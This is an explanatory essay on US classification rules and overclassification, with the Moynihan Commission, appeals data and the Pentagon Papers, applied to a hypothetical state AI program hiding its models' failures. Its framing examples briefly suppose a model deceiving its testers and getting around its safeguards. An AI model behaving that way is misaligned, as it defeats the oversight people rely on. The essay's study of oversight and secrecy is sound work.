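# Overclassification and the use of secrecy to hide errors: would a state AI program conceal its own failures?

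## What is classification, and when is it too much?

Classification is an official decision that information must stay secret because its release could damage national security. Armies, intelligence services and nuclear laboratories have worked under such decisions for decades, and a state AI program, meaning a government-owned or government-directed project to build the most capable AI models, probably would too. Suppose the program's staff discovered that their model had been deceiving its testers. They might have sound reasons to keep the details from a rival state. They might also want to keep the whole matter from Congress, or from the team in the next building, mainly to protect their careers. Since 1972 American rules have forbidden officials to classify information in order to hide errors or embarrassment, but someone who sees only the classification marking cannot tell whether it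 protects national security or hides a mistake.

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, or limiting who can use it. Evidence that a model is misaligned, or that a safeguard failed, is mostly documents and data. A test result might show how often the model gave its testers a false account of what it had done. A staff incident report might describe how a model got around a restriction and when staff noticed. A monitoring log records the model's actions and marks where a person or another program raised an alarm. Such documents usually mix sensitive and harmless material. A report on a failed safeguard may contain the exact prompts that defeated it, which an adversary could reuse, alongside the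 finding that it failed, which would help an adversary much less.

### How information becomes secret

The American classification system is based mainly on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, approving what the army and navy were already doing, and Harry Truman added the Top Secret level in 1950, as David recounts in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (2007). The current order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), were still based on it in July 2026. Congress could legislate its own procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017), but outside the nuclear field it has mostly left the matter to the president. A president who wanted different secrecy rules for an AI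 program could therefore make much of the change by signing a new order.

An official who classifies information picks one of three levels, based on the harm to national security that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause. The level is Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order gives no scale for telling serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so the choice between Secret and Top Secret depends a good deal on the official's judgement.

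Information can be made secret in this way only if it meets four conditions. The official making the decision must have original classification authority, the power to declare something secret for the first time. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall into one of eight subject categories. And the official must conclude that its release could reasonably be expected to do damage. The second condition is important for AI because a state program's test results would meet it from the first day, while a private company's would not unless the government commissioned or controlled them.

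Few people hold original classification authority. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 across 19 agencies, 694 of whom can classify information up to Top Secret. The office (ISOO) is part of the National Archives and oversees the classification system. Nearly everyone else with a security clearance can do derivative classification, which means marking a new document as classified because it repeats information that is already classified or covered by a classification guide. An engineer who pastes a Secret figure into a slide, for example, has to mark the slide Secret. The engineer must follow the original classifier's judgement about damage rather than make a new one.

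A classification guide lists which facts about a program are secret, at what level and for how long. Agencies were using more than two thousand of them when the 2009 order appeared, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. In a state AI program, the guide would probably matter more than any single classification decision. One line, such as "results of deception tests: Secret", would classify thousands of reports before anyone wrote them. The official who signs a guide must hold original classification authority and must either be responsible for the information or be the agency's senior official for classification. So the manager responsible for a model's failures may well be the person who decided in advance to make them secret.

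Classification guides are often poor. ISOO's inspectors reviewed nine of them in fiscal year 2024, from the Commerce and State departments and from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found eight deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. The inspectors also read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether a document should be secret, so the 34% figure is not a measure of overclassification.

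Under the order, the official who classifies information sets a date or event for its release. If the official cannot settle on an earlier one, the term is ten years, or up to 25 if the material is sensitive enough. Longer terms apply to the identities of human sources and to key designs of weapons of mass destruction. AI models go out of use in much less than ten years, so even the default term would keep a finding about a model secret long after anyone could do anything about the model.

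### Who may read it

A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a given level. To read a particular file, that person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which in practice means a job that requires the information in it. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance who works on one part of an AI program could have no right to read test results from another part.

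Special access programs limit information to even fewer people. Under the Obama administration's order, only a handful of officials, including the secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. They must find that specific information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal rules would not protect it. The intelligence agencies have an equivalent called controlled access programs. Some of these are "unacknowledged", meaning that only people with access know they exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can limit ISOO's access to its director alone.

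Congress hears about the Pentagon's special access programs, but sometimes only a few members do. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, no such program may begin until the defense committees have had 30 days' notice. The Secretary of Defense may omit details from reports to the committees on national security grounds, and then gives those details only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. According to the Federation of American Scientists, eight legislators are allowed to know about the most restricted programs, which are called "waived" programs.

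Nuclear weapons have a separate classification regime, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the kind that can fuel a weapon or a reactor), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has removed from the category. The Department of Energy treats such data as secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide, even if the government had no part in producing it. *A Description of the Current System*, a chapter in the National Academies' 1995 review of the department's secrecy, calls such data "born classified".

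### Which rules could reach AI

Findings about AI models fall under the ordinary classification system, where information is secret only if an official decides it should be or has already signed a guide that covers it. At least one kind of finding also falls under the nuclear rules. If a model explained to a tester how to design a nuclear weapon, the transcript would probably contain Restricted Data, and the record of that failed safeguard would, for good reason, be secret from the moment it was created.

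Two of the eight subject categories in section 1.4 of the order fit AI most easily. Category (e) is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Category (g) covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, projects and plans when they relate to national security. A model that deceives its testers or whose safeguards fail literally has a vulnerability, so category (g) covers an AI system's failures at least as easily as its successes.

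The information must fit a category, and the official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosing it could cause. The damage is easy to describe for a working method of defeating the safeguards on a model that the military relies on. It is harder to describe for the bare fact that a retired model lied in tests, though a determined official could argue that a rival would learn from it how far the program had got. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This might keep general findings about why models deceive unclassified, but it might have little effect in a program whose whole purpose is national security.

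Agencies must also mark which portions of a document are classified and, where feasible, put a small classified part into a separate addendum. If officials followed these rules faithfully, they could circulate a report on a failed safeguard with its conclusion unclassified and its prompts kept secret. But they may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the collection reveals something damaging that no single item does. A table of a model's failures, assembled from a hundred unclassified test runs, might qualify.

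The classification system already covers some AI testing. The AI order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

### When secrecy is too much

Overclassification means classifying information that does not need it, or classifying it too high or for too long. Under the executive order on classification, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower. But the order expressly creates no right to enforce this in court, and the rule applies only if the official has doubts.

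The problem is old and persistent. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000, spent much of 2025 on it. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) includes a case of secrecy that has arguably lasted too long: a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence reporting on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted the summary released, but it was still classified more than two decades later. The board blamed weaknesses in the declassification process and a lack of resources, and did not accuse anyone of hiding a mistake.

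That restraint is sensible, because different motives can produce the same result. One motive is caution, when an official is unsure and fears releasing something harmful more than withholding something harmless. Another is control, because an office that alone holds information can decide whom to tell and when, which helps it in fights over budgets and policy. The third is concealment, the use of secrecy to protect an official or agency from blame, embarrassment or legal action. An official may have all three motives at once and admit only to caution.

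The paperwork rarely shows whether classification was justified or used to hide an error. An original classifier has to record a concise reason, but citing the relevant subject category is enough. A careful official and a frightened one would both write "1.4(g)" at the top of a report on a failed safeguard.

A better clue to motive is who was denied the information. Classification is meant to keep information from foreign adversaries, and it also keeps it from the public, since nobody can publish a fact to Americans alone. The public's ignorance therefore proves little about why an official chose secrecy. Withholding information from overseers is more telling. These are people outside a secret program's management who are entitled to check it, such as inspectors general (the watchdogs inside government agencies), congressional committees and courts. They can read secrets under secure conditions,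 so the risk in telling them is that one of them leaks or loses the information. That risk is real and grows with every added reader, which is a legitimate reason for short access lists. Still, an agency needs a much better reason to refuse a cleared inspector the results of a safety test than to refuse a newspaper.

Overseers can also lack information even when nobody refuses to provide it. Each member of the House of Representatives may have at most two cleared aides in a personal office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), and those aides may not hold the extra access that the most sensitive intelligence requires. A member who heard a technical briefing on a model's deceptive behaviour might have nobody on staff who could read the report behind it, and would have to rely on the briefer.

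Need-to-know rules can unintentionally keep a finding from colleagues, an audience people tend to forget. When Congress tightened its oversight of controlled access programs for fiscal year 2022, it was partly concerned that overclassification kept material from people who needed it to do their jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a state AI program, those people would include the engineers training the next model, who could easily repeat a fault that another team had already documented.

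## How much is classified without need, and why?

Nobody has a reliable count of how much the American government classifies, or how much of that is classified without need. The last government-wide figures cover fiscal year 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which repeat existing secrets. That is roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The remaining evidence comes from official inquiries, guesses by people who had read many classified documents, and the results of appeals and inspections. All of it suggests that needless classification is common,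 but it is much weaker evidence about why.

### The Moynihan Commission

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) conducted the broadest inquiry. It is usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. Congress created it in April 1994 to find ways of classifying less, so that the government could better protect its real secrets, and to review how agencies grant security clearances. Congress had ordered only one such inquiry before, in 1955.

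*Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) recounts that President Clinton appointed four of the twelve members and the party leaders in Congress appointed two each. Several had spent their careers in classified work. John Deutch was running the CIA when he served, Martin Faga had run the agency that operates America's spy satellites, and Alison Fortier directed a missile defense program at Lockheed Martin. The politicians ranged from Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, to Moynihan, a Democrat. All twelve members approved all sixteen recommendations. A panel like that had little reason to exaggerate the secrecy system's faults, so its agreement carries some weight.

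*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, mainly found that agencies classified more than national security required. The number of classification actions had fallen to its lowest since the Information Security Oversight Office began counting in 1979, but officials still took an estimated 3.6 million in 1995. The commission thought they acted more from habit than from any judgement about risk. The executive order then in force told them to consider the damage that disclosure might do, but not to weigh it against the drawbacks of secrecy or the benefits of release.

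Just under 400,000 of the 1995 actions were at the Top Secret level. Only 21,871 of them were original, though that is still about sixty new Top Secret decisions a day. The other 374,244 were derivative, so an average new secret turned up again in about 17 later documents. Moynihan asked in *Chairman's Foreword* whether the government could really have created 400,000 secrets in one year, each capable of doing exceptionally grave damage, which is a little unfair because that figure includes the derivative actions.

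The members also argued that reducing secrecy would improve security. If nearly everything is secret, staff stop taking the markings seriously, and the few facts that matter get no more care than the rest. The commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) that by the mid-1990s loyal officials were leaking classified material almost routinely to win policy disputes. Larry Combest, the Republican vice chairman, also saw a loss of respect for the system, but he was more cautious about reducing secrecy. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* (1997), he warned that hasty bulk declassification could expose intelligence sources, and he considered the duty to protect informants at least as important as the case for openness.

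### Secrecy as regulation, and as a culture

The commission treated secrecy as a form of government regulation that limits what people may know rather than what they may do. The government has published ordinary regulations in the Federal Register since 1935, and citizens have had a general procedure for contesting them since 1946. But nobody tells citizens which facts are secret, so they can hardly complain about these restrictions as they often do about other regulations. Officials who classify information therefore face little of the outside pressure that keeps other regulators in check, and they have to restrain themselves.

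Moynihan described a "culture of secrecy" in which officials assume that information should be secret and value it more when it is. One of his examples is a survey of a thousand Cubans that the social scientist Lloyd Free carried out in the spring of 1960, which found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The results were public, and American agencies received them. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was meant to set off a popular revolt but did not. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if someone had classified it. If his guess is right, the managers of a state AI program might pay less attention to a published paper about a model's faults than to a secret memo.

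VENONA, an Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage, is a better-documented case. The Army shared the results with the FBI from 1948 but did not inform the CIA until 1952, apparently because the Army and the FBI distrusted the agency's wartime predecessor, which Soviet agents had penetrated. Moscow learned of the project from an American cipher clerk in 1948, about four years before the CIA was told. Some VENONA information did reach President Truman, as Steven Aftergood pointed out in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), a review of Moynihan's later book on secrecy. Moynihan had believed that Truman never learned of the project.

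None of this required anyone to be hiding a mistake. The commission addressed that motive in its summary: "Secrecy exists to protect national security, not government officials and agencies." It also complained that officials used classification "too often to deny the public an understanding of the policymaking process". Elsewhere in the report, it described a persistent mixing of secrecy that protects the country with secrecy that increases an office's power, and it expected some officials to welcome the protection from scrutiny.

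The report quotes Senator John Kerry, who had led an investigation into American prisoners and missing soldiers of the Vietnam War. Kerry said in 1993 that of the thousands of documents his committee reviewed, perhaps a hundred or two hundred pages still mattered as secrets. He said the documents were classified, more often than not, "to hide negative political information, not secrets". Unlike most critics of secrecy, Kerry had seen the files, but he was inferring the motive from their contents. A page that looked merely embarrassing in 1993 might have described an operation still under way when a clerk classified it, and the clerk might not have noticed the embarrassing part.

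### The law that Congress did not pass

Moynihan and the commission's three other members from Congress turned its main proposal into the Government Secrecy Act, which they introduced in both houses on May 7, 1997. It would have allowed officials to classify information only if they could show a need. They would have had to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Information would normally have stayed secret for no more than ten years, and for more than thirty only in a few cases. A national center would have coordinated declassification. The bill also stated that it did not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress.

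The bill got further than most such efforts. In March 1998 the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders became cosponsors, and in June the Governmental Affairs Committee approved a tougher version. According to Relyea, it would have required a written justification for every classification decision, including derivative ones, and would have moved ISOO into the Executive Office of the President and given it more power. It would also have prevented courts from reviewing classification decisions. In July the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, but Congress never passed it.

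Congress may have been part of the problem. Aftergood pointed out that in 1997 majorities in both houses opposed publishing even the total intelligence budget, and that in 1998 Congress suspended for several months a presidential program that automatically declassified old records. He also doubted that a law would have achieved much, because the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets and hundreds of millions of pages had still accumulated.

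Presidents and departments declassified a good deal without a new law. Under an order that Clinton signed in 1995, agencies declassified about 400 million pages in two years, roughly a fifth of the backlog of historical records. The Department of Energy released more after 1993 than in the previous five decades combined, largely because its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wanted it to. Aftergood also credited advocacy groups, which had sued agencies or threatened to. So a determined leader can change the culture of secrecy fairly quickly, though a later leader can reverse the change.

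The 2009 executive order on classification later adopted some of the commission's ideas. It set up a National Declassification Center and included the commission's rule on significant doubt, but not the rule that an official must weigh the public benefit before making something secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute was still urging Congress to legislate in September 2026.

### What insiders have guessed

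The most quoted estimates come from a House hearing in August 2004. Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, estimated that about half of all classification was needless. J. William Leonard, then the director of ISOO, thought it was more than half, but he was counting information that might well meet the legal criteria for classification and still should not be secret. Both gave their estimates in answer to a congressman's question, without having drawn a sample of classified material.

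Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. He had read many documents, but they all concerned one subject, and he read them after the attacks had made much of it public. In September 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* was still calling for a review of the commission's intelligence summary and its notes of interviews with senior officials.

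Other guesses are higher. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. William Florence, a retired Air Force security official, put the needless share at 99.5% during the Pentagon Papers affair. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz examined scientific and technical information and concluded that the government could usefully cut the classified amount by perhaps as much as 90%, partly by keeping things secret for less time. Since a model's test results are technical information, this estimate is the closest to the case of AI, but it is more than half a century old and was also a judgement rather than a count.

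These people were estimating different things. Leonard asked whether secrecy was wise, Kerry asked whether a document still mattered, and the Seitz task force asked how much secrecy the country could do without. An official may be right to mark a troop movement Secret, but if he never returns to the file, the document would count as needlessly classified by Kerry's standard a year later.

The estimates do agree that too much is classified, and many of the people who made them had every reason to defend the system. A Pentagon commission concluded in 1985 that too much was classified, and much of it at too high a level, while admitting that nobody had verifiable figures on how much classified material the department produced. The Joint Security Commission, a panel advising the Pentagon and the CIA, wrote in *Classification Management* (1994) that the system "has grown out of control". It is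 hard to believe that they were all wrong about the general problem, but their statements don't justify applying a figure of 50% or 90% to a new program.

### What appeals and inspections add

Appeals are better evidence, because someone has to read the document and decide whether to release it. If an agency denies a public request to declassify a document, and denies it again on internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Justice Department are all represented on it, as are the Director of National Intelligence's office, the staff of the National Security Council and the National Archives, so most of its members come from institutions that keep secrets.

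The panel often overrules agencies. In its first years it ruled on 151 documents and fully upheld the agency on 25. In fiscal year 2017 it fully upheld 7% of agency decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office's figures for fiscal year 2024 are similar to those from the panel's first years.

| ISCAP decisions | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First years, 151 documents | 82 (54%) | 44 (29%) | 25 (17%) |
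| Fiscal 2024, 33 documents | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |
| Fiscal 2024, the same documents by page (436) | 140 (32%) | 258 (59%) | 38 (9%) |

Full release was the most common result in 2024 when counted by document, but partial release was the most common when counted by page, because the six documents that the panel released in part were long. A 100-page report counts as partially released even if only one line is blacked out.

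The four-fifths figure can't be used to estimate how many of all classified documents should be public, because people appeal when they expect to win. Suppose an agency has refused to release 1,000 documents and 100 of those refusals were wrong, an error rate of 10%. Requesters usually have some idea which refusals are weak, from a document's date and subject or from the agency's earlier releases. Say they appeal 40 of the 100 bad refusals and 10 of the 900 good ones. If the panel overturns the 40 bad ones, it reverses 40 of 50 appeals, or 80%, which is eight times the agency's error rate.

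The age of the documents also matters, because a reversal decades later shows that secrecy lasted too long but is little evidence of whether it was needed at the start. One of the appeals that the panel decided in 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and another concerned military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The officials who classified those papers may have been right to do so.

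Only one appeal in 2024 came from inside the system, from someone at the National Security Agency who was authorized to hold the information and thought its classification was wrong. The panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret. One case is too few to judge success rates, but it suggests that disputes over information still in use, the kind an engineer in a state AI program would have, seldom reach the panel. Requesters can appeal only over documents they know or guess to exist, so the most closely held programs hardly appear in these figures.

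The reversals do show that the agencies' own peers often thought the refusals were mistaken. Representatives of the Pentagon and the intelligence services read the same pages and were willing to release much of the material.

ISOO's inspections cover newer material, but they mostly check whether the paperwork is in order. Of the eight deficient classification guides in fiscal 2024, two lacked a signature or did not properly name the responsible official, two did not give a classification level for each item, one did not properly specify when secrecy should end, and three lacked clear reasons or instructions. A missing signature does not lead anyone to classify information that should be public. The last three guides are more worrying, because a user who is unsure will usually choose secrecy.

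One agency's course for derivative classifiers also left out required material on the order's prohibitions, which include the section 1.7 ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency, error or embarrassment. Some staff there may not have known about the ban. These inspections are limited evidence about large secret programs, however, because four of the five agencies that ISOO inspected mainly used other agencies' secrets and created few of their own.

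### Why a careful official classifies too much

A manager in a hypothetical state AI program must decide whether to classify a report on a fault in a model. If the report is unclassified, there is a 1% chance that an adversary will exploit it and do the country 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. Classifying it would do 50 units of harm, because other teams would not hear of the fault and would repeat it. The country is therefore better off if the report stays unclassified.

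The manager faces different risks. If an adversary exploits the report, the manager loses a clearance and probably a career, which we can call a loss of 100 units. At a 1% chance of exploitation, the manager's expected loss from leaving the report unclassified is 1 unit. If the manager classifies it without need, there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that anybody notices and objects, and the penalty is a mild reprimand worth 5 units, so the expected loss is 0.005 units. Secrecy therefore makes the manager's expected loss two hundred times smaller, even though it harms the country five times as much as openness does.

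The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend closely on them. With the same penalties, the chance of being caught overclassifying would have to rise from 0.1% to 20% before the manager became indifferent. Nothing suggests that it is close to that. ISOO's inspectors read 161 documents in fiscal 2024, about one for every 300,000 derivative decisions counted in 2017. Agencies also inspect themselves, and reported the equivalent of 649 full-time staff doing so in 2024, so the true chance of a check must be higher. But those inspectors work for the same agency as the person who chose the marking.

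Ordinary staff mark nearly all the documents, and they cannot count on the leniency often shown to officials who reveal secrets. Moynihan wrote that the rule for ordinary staff was "stamp, stamp, stamp". When he complained that there were no sanctions for disclosure, he was thinking mostly of senior people, who leak to win arguments and keep the most delicate decisions off paper.

*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a 2011 Brennan Center report by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro, lists five incentives to overclassify: the culture of secrecy, the wish to conceal misconduct or incompetence, the wish to carry out a policy without interference, fear of the consequences of failing to protect something sensitive, and other demands on the classifier's time. It adds that classifying is easy and that hardly anyone is held accountable for doing it improperly. Time pressure probably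 matters more than it sounds. An engineer with forty slides to finish can copy the marking from the last set in a second, but working out which slides are harmless might take an afternoon.

Officials who classify information don't pay for protecting it out of their own budgets. The Government Secrecy Act's sponsors put the cost of the secrecy system to taxpayers at more than $5.2 billion in 1996, including guards, safes and background checks.

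A bureaucracy also has its own interest in secrecy, apart from anyone's fear or haste. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose work the Moynihan Commission discussed at its first hearings, argued early in the twentieth century that officials owe much of their power to knowing things that elected politicians do not. In his view, a bureaucracy therefore prefers a badly informed parliament and keeps its knowledge and intentions secret well beyond what its work requires. Weber accepted that some secrecy serves a real purpose, for instance in dealing with foreign powers, but he thought the habit spreads to matters where it serves only the bureaucracy. On this account, a state AI program would tend to withhold even excellent test results from Congress.

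### Telling concealment from caution

If the manager had caused the fault in the model, an unclassified report would also bring certain embarrassment, a further loss of 20 units. The manager's personal loss from openness would rise from 1 unit to 21, while the loss from secrecy would stay at 0.005. The manager would still classify the report, so a manager with something to hide makes the same decision as an honest but nervous one.

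Their choices differ only when a report is almost harmless. If the chance that an adversary could use it falls to one in 100,000, the nervous manager expects to lose 0.001 units from openness and 0.005 from secrecy, and so leaves the report unclassified. The manager with something to hide still faces 20 units of embarrassment from openness, and so classifies it. A search for concealment should therefore focus on documents with almost no security value. If officials classify the embarrassing ones much more often than the dull ones, caution alone cannot explain the difference.

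Such a study would need a random sample of documents. Reviewers with clearances would rate how sensitive each document was, and other reviewers would rate how embarrassing it was, with neither group knowing whether an official had classified it. ISCAP's files include documents that the panel has already identified as safe to release, but the files are not a random sample. Journalists and historians go looking for embarrassing documents, so these would be overrepresented whatever the officials' motives had been.

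None of the figures above were gathered in this way. The panel's reversals, ISOO's deficient guides and the insiders' percentages are all counts or guesses of errors, and they don't separate errors made from fear from those made to save face. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, later wrote that officials who classify worry mainly about embarrassment, but that too was one man's judgement. Goitein and Shapiro list concealment and fear of repercussions separately, which is a reason to expect both in any large program, but their list doesn't show how common each is.

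Some concealment also leaves no classified document to count. In 1996 the Senate's intelligence committee examined President Clinton's decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia through Croatia, and found that nobody had put the decision in writing. The deputy secretary of state explained that written records are more likely to become public and do harm. A test of an AI model is harder to keep off the record because the software usually logs it automatically, but there is no such log when officials decide not to run the test.

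## What did the Pentagon Papers and the Vietnam War record show?

In June 1971 the United States government had to tell judges, item by item, what harm would follow if two newspapers printed a secret study of the Vietnam War. The study and nearly all of the government's sealed argument are now public, so anyone can compare the harm the government predicted with the documents themselves, which is possible in few other disputes over secrecy.

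### A study hidden from the president

Officials in the office of the Secretary of Defense wrote the Pentagon Papers while Lyndon Johnson was president. The study covered American decisions on Vietnam from 1945 to 1967 in 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. Journalists writing about it accused the war's architects of ignoring sound intelligence advice against bombing and of misleading the public about the danger of defeat.

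Every page of the Pentagon Papers carried the marking "Top Secret-Sensitive". Officially, this was because a compilation takes the classification level of its most secret item. Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, reports two other explanations from Morton Halperin, the Pentagon official who oversaw the study. The word "Sensitive" had no basis in the classification rules, and Halperin testified that officials often used it to keep politically embarrassing material from colleagues and especially from Congress. In 1992 he added that the real purpose of the sweeping classification was to stop Johnson from learning of the study, because the people working on it expected him to cancel it.

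If Halperin was right, officials misused classification to hide a critical study from the president. Yet the same secrecy let them write a candid record of failure. A safety team in a state AI program might also want to hide its work from its leaders so that it could record failures candidly.

Congress had no more success than Johnson. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the Pentagon in November 1969 to declassify the study. An official reviewed it, but 19 months after Fulbright's request every page was still Top Secret.

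### What the government told the courts

Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department official, gave most of the study to *The New York Times*, which began publishing it on June 13, 1971. President Nixon's first reaction was fairly mild, since the study ended before he took office. According to Sims, Nixon changed his mind largely because Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him he would look like a "weakling" if he did nothing. The study embarrassed earlier administrations rather than Nixon's, so simple face-saving is a poor explanation for the lawsuit his administration brought.

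The government sued the *Times* on June 15 and *The Washington Post* three days later. At first it argued that the Top Secret marking was reason enough to stop publication, but the judges wanted examples. Murray Gurfein, who heard the *Times* case, found no convincing threat to security in the testimony, only a "general framework of embarrassment". By June 25 both cases had reached the Supreme Court, which set the argument for the next morning.

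Erwin Griswold, the Solicitor General, represented the government in the Supreme Court. Three days earlier, he had argued the *Post* case in a lower court without ever having seen the study. He then asked senior officials from the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to name the most dangerous items. He listed 41, cut the list to 11 and described those in a sealed brief. He later said he would have claimed fewer if colleagues had not wanted more.

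The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* on June 30 by six votes to three. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which would allow a ban only if publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The present test for classifying a document is far easier to meet, because an official need only reasonably expect damage. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, and Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but both voted to allow it. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that officials had classified the study unnecessarily.

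### The eleven items

The documents themselves are better evidence. Sims and the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, each went through the brief item by item, the Archive in its *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*. Nine of the brief's eleven claims look weak when compared with the pages they refer to.

| What the brief wanted kept secret | The harm it predicted | What Sims or the National Security Archive found |
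|---|---|---|
| Remarks about allies | Offended allies would slow the withdrawal of American troops | The diplomatic volumes mention Australia five times, South Korea twice and Thailand once, never rudely |
| CIA and NSA activities | Exposure of agents still at work | The study names one clandestine officer, who had left the CIA by 1971 |
| Plans of SEATO, a regional alliance, for war in Laos | Enemies would learn the plans | The plans dated from 1961, and by 1971 American law barred sending troops to Laos |
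| An estimate of Soviet reactions to the war | Insight into American intelligence | One paragraph lists obvious options, such as sending volunteers |
| An estimate of Soviet arms supplies | Unspecified "serious consequences" | The estimate has no numbers, and the government's own edition cut the footnote on one page but printed it on another |
| A memo on using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand | Unspecified serious consequences | Washington had made nuclear threats against China in several earlier crises |
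| A 1968 telegram from the ambassador in Moscow | He would lose his usefulness in arms talks | Illness had already kept him from the talks in spring 1971 |
| Talks between South Vietnamese and Laotian officers | Bad reactions from other nations | South Vietnam had since invaded Laos |
| Contacts about prisoners of war | Go-betweens would stop helping | The diplomatic volumes mention prisoners eight times in over 1,000 pages |

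Neither reader was neutral, since the National Security Archive campaigns for the release of government records and Sims was suing the Justice Department for the rest of the sealed brief. But they quote the passages, and it is hard to see from the Soviet estimate why anyone worried about its release. Their count of remarks about allies is less conclusive, because it covers only the diplomatic volumes and Griswold may have meant the whole study.

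Several of the rebuttals also depend on the date, as do many of the appeals panel's reversals. A war plan for Laos that was useless in 1971 may have been a real secret in 1961. Even in 2011, when officials were preparing the complete study for release, they argued that a passage of eleven words could still do grave damage, according to the National Security Archive. They eventually released the study without deletions.

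### The claims that were harder to dismiss

The first item in Griswold's brief was four volumes on secret attempts to negotiate an end to the war. Canada, Poland, Italy, Romania and Norway had all carried messages, and the government feared that they would refuse to do so again if the newspapers exposed their role. Sims considers this the government's strongest claim, and perhaps its only serious one. Ellsberg gave those volumes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee but withheld them from the newspapers because he "didn't want to get in the way of the diplomacy".

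The newspapers did not have the diplomatic volumes, the most sensitive part of the study, so the lack of harm in 1971 is no evidence about what publishing them would have done. George Herring, the historian who later edited those volumes, doubted that publication would have hurt the long-deadlocked peace talks in Paris. That is a reasonable guess, but it was never tested.

The other difficult item concerned the NSA. Griswold warned that the study would show enemies which of their messages the Americans could read. The National Security Archive replies that the study contained no communications intelligence, since its authors had no clearance for it. Sims, however, cites James Bamford, who wrote a history of the agency. According to Bamford, one volume referred, without identifying the source, to conversations of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the NSA had picked up from car telephones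 in Moscow. The *Times* never printed that volume, but a copy reportedly reached the Soviet embassy, and the intercepted conversations promptly became much more mundane.

The two accounts can't both be right about what the volumes held, and the timing doesn't prove that the study caused the change. Still, Bamford's story describes a real problem, because a sentence that looks harmless to an outsider can reveal to an adversary exactly where a microphone is. Sims could not settle the matter, since in 1993 the government was still withholding two paragraphs of this part of the brief.

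David Rudenstine, a law professor who obtained many of the sealed records, has made the best case for the government. In work that Sims discusses, he argues that the government's claims were more specific than critics had assumed and that the Justice Department sincerely feared for national security. If officials had only wanted to frighten the press, they could have opened a grand jury investigation, which carried less risk of a public defeat. Rudenstine also thinks they had a reasonable case for a few more days to search 2.5 million words for dangerous passages.

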